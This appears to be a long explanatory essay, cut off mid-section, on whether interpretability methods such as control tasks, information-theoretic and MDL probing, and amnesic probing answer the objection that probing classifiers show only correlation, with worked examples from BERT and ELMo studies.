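# Have newer interpretability methods answered the correlational critique of probing?

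## What a probe measures and what is inferred from it

Probing is a method for studying what information a trained neural network holds at a given stage of its computation. A researcher records the network's internal numbers while it processes a set of inputs and labels each input with a property of interest, such as the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a review. The researcher then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the numbers contain information about the property. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

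Critics soon objected, mostly to the inference that a network represents or relies on a property because a classifier can predict that property from the network's internals. Researchers have since proposed methods that edit, decompose or trace those internals, partly to justify that inference. Whether the newer methods succeed depends on which of at least three objections they are meant to answer.

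### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, mixing in information from other positions, and the model computes its output from the last layer's vectors. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. BERT, a 2018 model used in much of the probing literature, has 12 layers, and each of its activations has 768 numbers. It is trained to fill in hidden words.

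Take the sentence "the boy with the keys locks the door". The verb is singular because its subject, "boy", is singular, although the plural "keys" stands closer to it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, hide the verb in sentences of this kind and check whether BERT gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. To find out whether the activation *h* at the hidden verb's position contains the subject's number, a researcher collects many such sentences, labels each subject singular or plural, and fits

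p(singular | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* · *h* is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, *b* is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the network. A probe of this form is called a linear probe. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe separates singular subjects from plural ones with a flat boundary. A property is decodable if a trained probe of this kind can recover it from the activations better than some stated baseline.

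In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of probe on BERT with sentences from Wikipedia. For visible nouns and verbs, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty about number at every layer, as expected, since the form of the word shows its number. When the verb was hidden, its vector contained no information about number before the first layer, because the same placeholder replaces the verb in every sentence. The information then grew from layer to layer, and by the middle of the network a linear probe could recover almost all of it, so it must have come from elsewhere in the sentence. The probe does not show which word it came from or what the network then does with it.

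Belinkov's notation makes it easier to see what such a result depends on. An original model *f* maps inputs *x* to outputs *ŷ*, after training on an original dataset D_O. At layer *l* it produces the activation f_l(*x*). The probe *g* maps f_l(*x*) to a predicted property *ẑ*, and a researcher trains and scores it on a probing dataset D_P. The resulting score is

Perf(*g*, *f*, D_O, D_P)

so accuracy is a joint fact about a network, a probe and two collections of data, and it takes further argument to credit it to the network alone. The network's own output *ŷ* plays no part in training the probe. Even the size of the number needs interpreting. Belinkov imagines a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Some researchers compare such a score with the result of always guessing the commonest label, others with a probe on a network whose weights are random. The second comparison can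 be sobering, since probes decode a good deal even from random networks.

There is also an information-theoretic reading. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets it out, following earlier work by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, in a paper that returns below (Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*). The mutual information between a property Z and the activation, meaning the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about Z, is I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*), where H stands for entropy. The probe's expected loss L on new data (its cross-entropy, the usual penalty for confident mistakes) can never be smaller than H(Z | *h*). It follows that

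I(Z; *h*) ≥ H(Z) − L

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits guarantees that the activation contains at least 0.9 bits of information about grammatical number. A probe that fails gives a bound near zero, but the activation could still contain any amount of that information in a form this probe cannot decode.

### Three objections

The memorisation objection is that the probe itself may have learned the task. Given enough labelled examples, a classifier can in effect store a list in which "boy" is singular and "keys" is plural, and use the activation only to identify the word. Its accuracy is then better evidence about *g* than about *f*. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which assign labels at random so that a probe can succeed only by memorising.

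The confounding objection is that the probe may detect something that merely correlates with the labelled property in its training data. In many English sentences, the last noun before the verb is the subject ("the boy locks the door"), so a probe trained on ordinary text can score well by using the grammatical number of the nearest noun. It would then wrongly predict "plural" for "the boy with the keys". Canby and colleagues guard against this in the probes they use for evaluation by discarding sentences until the number of the subject and the number of the nearest noun are statistically independent. This remedy works only for confounds that somebody has thought of. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, a 2022 paper, argues that for any classification task it is difficult to train a classifier that doesn't use spuriously correlated features.

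The non-use objection is that information may play no part in a network's behaviour even if it is present and the probe reads it correctly. Belinkov asks, "Does model f use the information discovered by probe g?" Here, a network uses information if changing that information inside the network changes the behaviour in question. Lasri and colleagues make the same distinction, calling an encoding "functional" if the network relies on it for its predictions and "spurious" if it may not.

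*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey, puts all three worries into one paragraph under the name "The Probe Causality Problem". They are separate worries, because each can hold when the other two don't. Suppose a network makes agreement errors because it follows the nearest noun. A probe labelled "subject number" that actually reads the nearest noun is then reading something the network uses, but the label is wrong. A probe may also have memorised its word list when the network does compute number and depend on it, in which case the researcher's conclusion is true but the probe is no evidence for it. Control tasks and balanced datasets don't involve looking at the network's output, so they can't answer the objection that the network doesn't use what the probe finds. An edit that changes the output may still have worked through a confound.

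### A network that ignores what the probe reads

A network small enough to check by hand isolates the non-use objection. Let each input have a number *z*, equal to +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The network computes the activation

*h* = (h1, h2, h3) = (*z*, *z*, noise)

and outputs sign(h1), with +1 standing for "locks" and −1 for "lock". A probe that reports sign(h2) is right on every input. It has no fitted weights, so it has memorised nothing, and h2 equals *z* by construction, so there is no confound. Now set h2 to zero. The output is still sign(h1), and not one answer changes. Set h1 to zero instead and the output no longer depends on *z* at all.

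Overwriting part of an activation while the network runs is an intervention. An intervention that deletes something, such as setting h2 to zero, is an ablation. Erasure is a more careful edit that aims to stop a reader from recovering a property from the activation. Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. In the toy network, patching h1 from a plural sentence into a singular one switches the output from "locks" to "lock", while patching h2 has no effect.

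The toy example also shows that equally accurate probes can give opposite results when their directions are removed. Suppose the researcher trains a linear probe on all three numbers. Its weighted sum is w1·*z* + w2·*z* + w3·noise, which equals (w1 + w2)·*z* + w3·noise, so the first two weights affect its prediction only through their sum. The weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (½, ½, 0) all predict *z* perfectly, and the usual penalty on large weights favours the last. Removing the direction (0, 1, 0) from the activation leaves the behaviour intact, but removing (½, ½, 0) turns (*z*, *z*, noise) into (0, 0, noise) and destroys it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Position*, a paper arguing that interpretability needs the vocabulary of causal inference. Many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, and predictive success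 does not show which of them, if any, the network uses.

Networks that learn from data can come close to this. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks on strings of nested brackets, in which every closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could decode the nesting depth at each position, and on harder versions of the task its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Ablating the depth direction in those versions did not reduce the network's accuracy. The researchers then blocked a single attention link, through which a layer moves information between positions, from the matching opener to the closing bracket. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a randomly chosen link. They also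 trained the same kind of network on English subject-verb agreement with up to three distracting nouns. Blocking the link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

Sharma and colleagues also intervened inside the computation that determines where attention goes, and the results indicate that the depth and distance directions take part in it. "Not used" therefore means only that removing this direction at this place did not change this behaviour. The networks are also tiny, and each of their tasks depends on finding one matching token, which may favour a single attention link over more diffuse computation.

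The evidence at this stage is more indirect in full-sized language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) takes trials on which a model answered incorrectly and trains a linear probe on the final layer to predict the correct answer. In one condition the probe succeeds 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The paper treats this as evidence for a "present but not used" hypothesis. The result shows that a probe can decode an answer that the model doesn't give. But the information may have influenced the output and been outweighed, and a probe cannot distinguish that from information the model didn't use.

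### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues classify claims of this kind using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Their running example is refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request.

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal at this layer |
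| Interventional | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will carry over to new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's refusal, what change to the activation would have caused it to refuse? | In this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other prompts |

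Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. A probe provides evidence only on the lowest rung, however accurate it is. If a linear probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy, Joshi and colleagues would conclude only that sentiment is linearly decodable from that layer. Ablation and patching provide evidence on the middle rung. They can show that a component makes a difference, but this does not show that it is the only one that could, since other pathways may produce the same behaviour. Evidence from the lowest rung may be enough for some purposes, though researchers disagree about which ones.

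Pearl's method for working out a counterfactual, the top rung, is to infer the hidden circumstances that produced the observed case, make the change, and work out the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching performs only the second step. For raw activations this seems too strict, because a frozen, deterministic network has no hidden circumstances to infer, and anyone can run the same input again with one activation changed. In the toy network, for example, a given singular sentence would still have produced "locks" had h2 been zero. Counterfactuals about properties are a real difficulty. "Had the network taken the subject to be plural" does not specify which activation to change, and many different edits would make a probe output "plural". Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual.

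They also tried to measure how often published claims go beyond their evidence. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, about 53 per cent of the claims used language from a higher rung than the method could support, and 12 per cent were two rungs too high, which is typical of probing results reported with the verb "encodes". Language models did most of the annotation, agreement between them was moderate, and a more lenient coding lowers the total to 47 per cent. The result also depends heavily on what "encodes" means. Joshi and colleagues place it on the top rung, while Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the conclusions that a probe can properly establish. Some of the disagreement over probing is therefore about the meaning of "encodes", and using the terms "decodable" and "used" instead avoids it.

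### Carrying information and using it

Philosophers of cognitive science had faced a similar question about when a brain state represents something rather than merely varies with it. Harding adapts their answers into three criteria for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it bears information about the property (Information), if the system uses that information to perform its task (Use), and if the pattern could in principle be wrong about the property (Misrepresentation). A successful probe shows that the activations meet the first criterion, but not whether they meet the other two.

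To test for Use, Harding asks for an intervention that reduces information about the property and leaves other information nearly unchanged. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the property, so every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them must recover less information about it after the intervention. Zeroing h2 in the toy network fails this requirement because a probe on h1 still reads *z* perfectly. The unchanged output therefore shows only that the network does not use h2, not that it does not use number.

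The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about grammatical number moves both to 50 per cent, that is evidence that the model uses this information to choose the verb. If the model now gives 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", its performance may have suffered, but the edit has damaged something other than number. An edit that scrambles the model's analysis of the sentence's structure could mislead more subtly, because it could produce the expected uncertainty about the verb for the wrong reason. The confounding objection to probes therefore applies to interventions too.

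Harding's test for misrepresentation examines a model's errors. Suppose a model completes the example sentence with "lock", and a researcher suspects that it has represented the subject as plural. The researcher corrects the activation so that the plausible probes now classify the subject as singular, again leaving other properties unchanged, and checks whether the model switches to "locks". If it does, the activation misrepresented the subject's number. If it does not, the error arose elsewhere, perhaps in a later layer that fails to use a correct representation of the number. No experiment can check every plausible probe or hold every other property fixed, and Harding offers the criteria as an ideal that experiments approximate to different degrees.

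## Whether the model or the probe holds the knowledge

Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't rule out memorisation, because new sentences mostly reuse words from the training data, and a probe that has stored a label for each word will still do well.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate such storage can make a probe. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which every word in a sentence has one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build the control task, they keep the sentences, the activations and the set of labels, but assign each distinct word one label at random, in proportion to how often the real labels occur. The word keeps that label in every context, so if "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective both in "a long run" and in "they run". They then train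 the same kind of probe on the random labels and test it on new sentences.

No network can have learned these labels before the experiment, and no rule connects one word's label to another's. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and recalling the label it had in training. Its best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in the training sentences, plus whatever it gets by chance on the rest. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

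selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model with two layers that combine each word's vector with information from the surrounding words. They compared linear probes with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP with one hidden layer computes weighted sums (here, 1,000), replaces the negative ones with zero, and predicts the label from weighted sums of the results. Hewitt and Liang trained the probes on almost 40,000 hand-annotated English sentences. For comparison, they also ran ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network of the same general type as ELMo.

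| Activations | Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One-layer MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the MLP gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Its score of 92.8 on the random task does not show that it memorised most of the real task, because the MLP trained on real labels is a separate probe and may have found a simpler rule than a list of words. Selectivity indicates how much a probe of this kind could have memorised, so a low value weakens the evidence without showing that memorisation took place.

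The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since 71.2 per cent is far above what guessing would give. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 numbers raised its selectivity to 16.6, and it still scored 97.2 on parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of restricting probes, but it did not help the MLPs on this task.

Using a simpler probe sacrifices more accuracy when the task is harder. In dependency edge prediction, the probe finds the word on which each word grammatically depends, as "boy" depends on "locks" in "the boy locks the door". The control task randomly assigns each word one of three fixed behaviours: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of activations with a single weight matrix, reached 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 on the control,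 a selectivity of 6.6. (The text of the paper gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for a probe trained with dropout.) The one-layer MLP reached 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Its extra 3.3 points on the real task may still reflect syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Probes on layer 1 of ELMo predict parts of speech more accurately than probes on layer 2 (97.2 to 96.6), as earlier studies also found, but probes on layer 2 are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes use word identity as a clue to the part of speech. If so, layer 1 may not represent parts of speech any better than layer 2. Hewitt writes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, that this reopens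 the question but does not confirm the hypothesis.

### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between a network that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. Let S be a sentence, Z a property such as the parts of speech of its words, and f(S) the activations that a network computes from the sentence at some layer. Processing data cannot add information about Z, a result known as the data-processing inequality, so the activations contain at most as much as the sentence. Now suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. With real-valued vectors, an exact coincidence has negligible probability. The sentence is then recoverable from its activations by some inverse function f⁻¹, and the same inequality applies in the other direction:

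I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; f(S)) ≥ I(Z; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(Z; S)

BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text does, and so would the activations of a random network that gave each sentence different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English, not BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to estimate this information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, since a lower loss gives a tighter lower bound on I(Z; *h*).

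Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", according to *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021). Visual information reaches the brain through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. Hewitt's blog post makes the same point about a camera, which has not learned to classify images just because someone can train a classifier on its photographs.

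The equality holds for a whole layer, or for a single vector if the entire sentence can be recovered from it. Lasri and colleagues' experiment with hidden verbs shows that it doesn't hold for every position. Probing one position can therefore show that information has moved there, even by Pimentel and colleagues' standard.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction. They split the probe's expected loss L into three terms:

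L = H(Z) − I(Z; *h*) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones given the activation. A low loss can come from an informative activation or from a probe that has learned the task well, the two explanations Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate. The defence succeeds only in part. A low loss on new data proves that the information is there, however well the probe has learned. But if two layers contain equal information, any difference between their losses must come from the KL term. The probe has learned the task better from one layer than from the other, so the comparison measures how easy the property is to extract.

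Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a meaningful question and urge researchers to define it properly. Their own experiments show why a definition is needed. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in English by just 0.16 bits out of 3.61. The estimates were lower in the other languages because the probes were imperfect and trained on limited data. The results also suggest that a part-of-speech probe can get most of its accuracy from the word's identity.

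One formal definition of extractable information was already available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer to a chosen family of predictors V, such as linear probes. Usable information is then

I_V(*h* → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | *h*)

where H_V is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in the family can reach, first without the activation and then with it. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can increase through computation. Suppose two input numbers *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they differ. The pair settles the answer, but the best loss for a linear probe on *a* and *b* is 1 bit, the same as guessing. If the next layer computes |*a* − *b*|, a linear probe can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. Usable information has risen from 0 bits to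 1, while mutual information was 1 bit throughout. On this definition a network can contribute something by making a property easier to read, and a probe with limited abilities is the right instrument for detecting it.

### Measuring the effort of learning

Minimum description length probing directly accounts for the probe's learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations x₁, …, xₙ. Only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps, because a label it gives probability *p* takes only −log₂ *p* bits to send. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the total must include the bits needed to get him one.

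In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = *n*. For the first block she uses no probe and spends log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain after each block. The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

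where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ stands for the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Take an invented example with 800 labels, each singular or plural, so that K = 2. One set of labels follows a regularity that the probe picks up quickly, and the other is random by word.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits, regular labels | Bits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 100 × 1.0 = 100 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 |
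| 101–200 | First 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.8 = 160 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| Total | | 230 | 560 |

Without a probe, each set would take 800 bits to encode. After training on all 800 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate, but the second would have needed far more examples to reach that accuracy.

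Voita and Titov found differences of this kind in ELMo. On its context-free word vectors, an MLP with two hidden layers scored higher on random labels (96.3 per cent) than on real parts of speech (93.7), since the random labels depend only on the word and the real ones also depend on context. But the code for the random labels was much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Of ten probe designs tested on these vectors, eight had higher accuracy on the random labels, but all ten had longer codes for them. Code length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. When they replaced the weights above the word vectors with random matrices, part-of-speech accuracy on layer 1 fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the code grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

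A second way of calculating the length, the variational code, explicitly includes the length needed to encode the probe's weights and prunes unnecessary ones. With real part-of-speech labels, the hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units to between 33 and 75 on their input side, compared with 137 to 481 for random labels. The calculation thus determines the probe's size, instead of the researcher choosing it.

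Voita and Titov rank layer 1 of ELMo above layer 2, with 96 kilobits against 115, which reverses the ranking by selectivity. Their figures for the control task largely explain the conflict. Random labels take 515 kilobits on layer 1 and 717 on layer 2, so subtracting the real task's figure from the control's, much as selectivity subtracts accuracies, would again favour layer 2. Both methods show that parts of speech are slightly easier to learn from layer 1 and that words are harder to memorise from layer 2. The rankings differ because only selectivity counts difficulty of memorisation in a layer's favour.

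### Simple and complex probes

Several researchers had preferred linear probes because a simple probe is less able to learn the task on its own. Pimentel and colleagues object that selecting for high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also point out that a lookup table with no trained weights would be nearly perfect on the control task. The table returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. If 4 per cent of test words are new and the most common label covers a quarter of cases, its accuracy is 1 − 0.04 × 0.75, or 97 per cent. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because a control task is supposed to reward only memorisation.

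Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspected that the MLP had detected "proper noun" and a misleading sign of plurality separately and combined them itself, which the linear probe was less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probe makes fewer errors overall, so it should misrepresent the activations less often. Both points can be right, because a probe can predict the labels better while combining information in a way the network never does.

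*Pareto Probing* (2020), by Pimentel and colleagues, takes a middle position. It recommends reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities and keeping only the probes for which no alternative is both simpler and more accurate. Ivanova and colleagues argue instead that the right complexity depends on the question. A researcher should place no limit on the probe's complexity when testing whether any trace of a property survives, but should use a probe that resembles the next stage of processing when testing whether that stage could easily use the property. Linear probes are a common stand-in for the next stage, but they resemble it only loosely because most transformations between the layers of a language model are nonlinear.

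### How well these tests answer the memorisation objection

The most direct way to check whether the model or the probe holds the knowledge is to test the probe on words that were not in its training data. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) do this for some of the properties they probe in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, including how often a token occurs in a reference text. They assign 80 per cent of the distinct tokens to training and the rest to testing, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising the value for each token. On the unseen tokens, a linear probe accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in log frequency. For parts of speech and the other grammatical and semantic labels, their training and test sets share words, and they rely on selectivity instead.

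Control tasks need more adaptation when the property does not belong to individual words. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to build one for properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to activations from a model's written-out reasoning. Its probes predict which of these activations will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves only the differences in success rate between positions. The probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.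 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

This second control also addresses part of the confounding objection, but only for position, which the researchers had identified beforehand. *Conditional probing* (2021) generalises the idea by comparing a probe that receives both a baseline and the activation with one that receives only the baseline. If the baseline is the context-free word vector, the difference estimates what the activation adds to knowing the word. Neither selectivity nor code length controls for an arbitrary confound. For example, a "subject number" probe could rely on the number of the nearest noun, which usually matches the subject's in ordinary English. The probe would then have high accuracy and a short code, and its control score would be low if the activation did not reveal the word's identity.

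Some researchers argue that their probes need no such control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that memorised words are not a concern in its setting and that its linear probe has the least possible capacity to memorise. The first argument depends on the details of the task. The second is weak by itself, because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe matched random labels 71.2 per cent of the time.

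Zhu and Rudzicz claim that it makes little difference whether a researcher randomises the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, or degrades the activations, as Pimentel and colleagues do by reducing them to word vectors. Their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. But Hewitt and Liang assign a label to each word, so any activation that reveals the word also reveals its label, which is why probes do so well on the control task. The empirical support is also weak. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, although measures that should agree closely, such as accuracy and loss on the same control, were no more strongly correlated.

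The memorisation objection has a good practical answer for properties of words. If a restricted probe succeeds on unseen words, or learns the real labels from far fewer examples than it needs for random labels, it is not relying mainly on a stored list. Selectivity alone is weaker evidence because it measures what a probe could memorise rather than what it did memorise.

### Why perfect selectivity does not show use

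Selectivity and code length are calculated from the activations at one layer and a set of labels. Replacing the network's later layers with ones that did not use the property would leave both scores unchanged.

The toy network with *h* = (*z*, *z*, noise) is an extreme example of this. The probe that reads h2, which the network ignores, is always right. The activation doesn't encode which word the subject is, so with a large vocabulary the same kind of probe would score about 50 per cent on random labels. Its selectivity is therefore about 50 points, the maximum for two equally common labels.

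Using a simple probe doesn't show that the network uses the property either. Ivanova and colleagues note that nobody had shown systematically that networks use the properties a probe can easily read, though this may seem likely. Belinkov describes an experiment with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy that suggests otherwise. They trained networks on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activations.

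## Removing the probed information and watching behaviour

The experiment that Belinkov describes comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020). It used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took a large dataset, kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and trained small sentence encoders on these 69,652 pairs. They also trained encoders of the same design on an equally large sample of the full dataset. One of the encoders averages the vectors of a recurrent network. A probe on the past-tense version of this encoder predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the full-dataset version. Chance is 50 per cent. Results were similar for the number of the subject and of the object.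 The probes could not have reached these scores by memorising words, because the target words in their test sentences were not targets in their training sentences.

Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. Even then, encoders trained only on the past tense did about as well as the comparison encoders (63.1 against 63.8). In a synthetic task, a network compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately when the network had fewer units.

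So training doesn't reliably remove information that a task doesn't require. But the tense experiment doesn't quite show that the networks ignored tense. Training on past-tense verbs alone neither rewards nor penalises sensitivity to tense, and the researchers didn't change how the networks represented tense internally to see whether the answers changed.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes testing whether a network uses a property by deleting that property from its activations. If the network uses the property for a task, the deletion should make it worse at the task. The main experiment deletes grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measures how often BERT's most probable word is still correct.

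They delete a property by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had designed to remove gender from word vectors. It starts with an ordinary linear probe. For a property with two values, the probe has one weight vector *w*, and the method subtracts from each activation its component along *w*:

P*h* = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

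The weighted sum *w* · P*h* is then zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell the two values apart. With more than two labels, the probe has one weight vector per label. These form the rows of a matrix W, and the projection removes all of them at once:

P = I − W⁺W

where I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The result lies in the nullspace of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero.

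A new probe can often still find the property in what remains. INLP therefore trains a second probe on the projected activations, removes its directions too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues stop when the probe's accuracy is within one percentage point of that baseline. In a toy example with the activation (*z*, *z*, noise), if the first probe has weights (0, 1, 0), the projection leaves (*z*, 0, noise). A second probe finds *z* in the first number, and removing its direction leaves (0, 0, noise).

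INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can read. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a classifier with one hidden layer was still 85.0 per cent accurate.

Any large edit may harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues add two controls. The first removes as many random directions as the erasure did. If that does as much damage, there is no evidence that the network used the property. The second restores the correct label by attaching a learned vector for that label to each erased activation. They then retrain the output layer and check whether word prediction recovers. If it doesn't, the erasure must have removed more than the label.

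For the results in the table below, BERT's input includes the words it must predict, so the task is only to reproduce each word from its own final activation. Before any edit, BERT does this 94.12 per cent of the time on the data for the first three properties and 94.00 per cent on the data for the others. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object, and a named-entity label marks names, such as those of people and places.

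| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) | After erasure (%) | After erasure, label restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 11.44 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 13.22 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 31.76 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
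| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 86.09 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 59.25 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 58.51 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information from BERT lowers its word-prediction accuracy from 94.12 to 12.31 per cent, compared with 56.47 per cent after random removal. Erasing information about where phrases start does not lower accuracy, although a probe can detect phrase starts with 85.12 per cent accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words but does not use phrase starts, at least at this point in the network.

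The errors also look like those of a model that has lost information about parts of speech. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict and erased coarse part-of-speech information, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent on determiners such as "the" and from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent on nouns. BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the erasure, and for 3,982 after it. This comes close to meeting Harding's requirement that the output get worse in the expected way.

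### How much the BERT results support

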